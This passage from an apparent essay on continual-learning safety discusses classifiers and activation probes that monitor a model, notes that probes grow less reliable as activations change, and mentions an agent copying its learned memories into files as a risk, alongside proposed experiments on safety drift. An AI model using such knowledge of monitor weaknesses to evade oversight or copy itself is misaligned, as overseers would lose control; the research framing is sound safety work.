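Some safeguards can stay outside the model. Chan suggests classifiers that check requests and answers during use, including probes that read the model's activations and need a fraction of the compute of a second language model. A frozen classifier could still block harmful requests and answers even if the model's own safety training no longer did. But she notes that researchers haven't yet applied such tools to continual learning. Probes are also less reliable if the activations they read change.

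Chan's more ambitious proposal borrows from the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who compared a person's beliefs to a web. Experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge, while those near the centre, such as the rules of logic, rarely change. A network might protect its central values like this, perhaps with methods such as EWC that already protect important weights. Chan suggests that solving continual learning in the right way may also avoid many of the alignment problems. Choosing which values to protect is difficult, however, because the same protection would prevent the model from unlearning a mistaken value.

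Text memories are easier to read and delete than weights, and an honest agent that remembers its past work could also give a fuller account of it. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the next essay in the series, therefore favours research that makes text-based learning more attractive to developers. Text also poses a safety risk, because an agent could copy everything it has learned in a few files.

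### Evidence that would favour each side

A long forecast would be a good test of the continuity view. After 20 updates on live data, researchers could publish predictions of a model's loss, refusal rate and speed of learning after 1,000 updates, and then keep updating the model. If the predictions were accurate, short fine-tuning experiments would be a reasonable guide to long deployments. A company that updates its model every five hours could finish the test in about seven months.

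Researchers could test whether a model's influence on its own data matters by starting two copies of CodeBot from the January checkpoint. One would learn from programmers' reactions to its own suggestions. The other would receive the same number of updates of the same size, but from the logs of a CodeBot that stayed frozen. If the first copy's behaviour moved much further, or in a different direction, that would be evidence that learning in deployment is more than ordinary fine-tuning, which leaves out this influence. If both copies changed in much the same way, the influence would matter less than critics fear, at least for this product.

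Researchers could also repeat the same short round of safety training after every hundredth update and record how much of the January behaviour it restores. A steady recovery would suggest that routine maintenance is enough to manage the effects of training that continues after the developers' own. If repairs took longer each time or stopped working, the earlier updates would have left damage that a test of a single update couldn't reveal.

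Choosing between notes and weights requires a different experiment, which Byrnes has described. Researchers could train a model on data that excludes linear algebra, then give one copy linear algebra textbooks in its context and train another copy on them. If both copies could go beyond the textbooks, HunterJay's approach would look sufficient even for difficult work. If only the copy trained on them could, companies would have a strong reason to deploy models whose weights keep changing, whatever the effect on evaluations.
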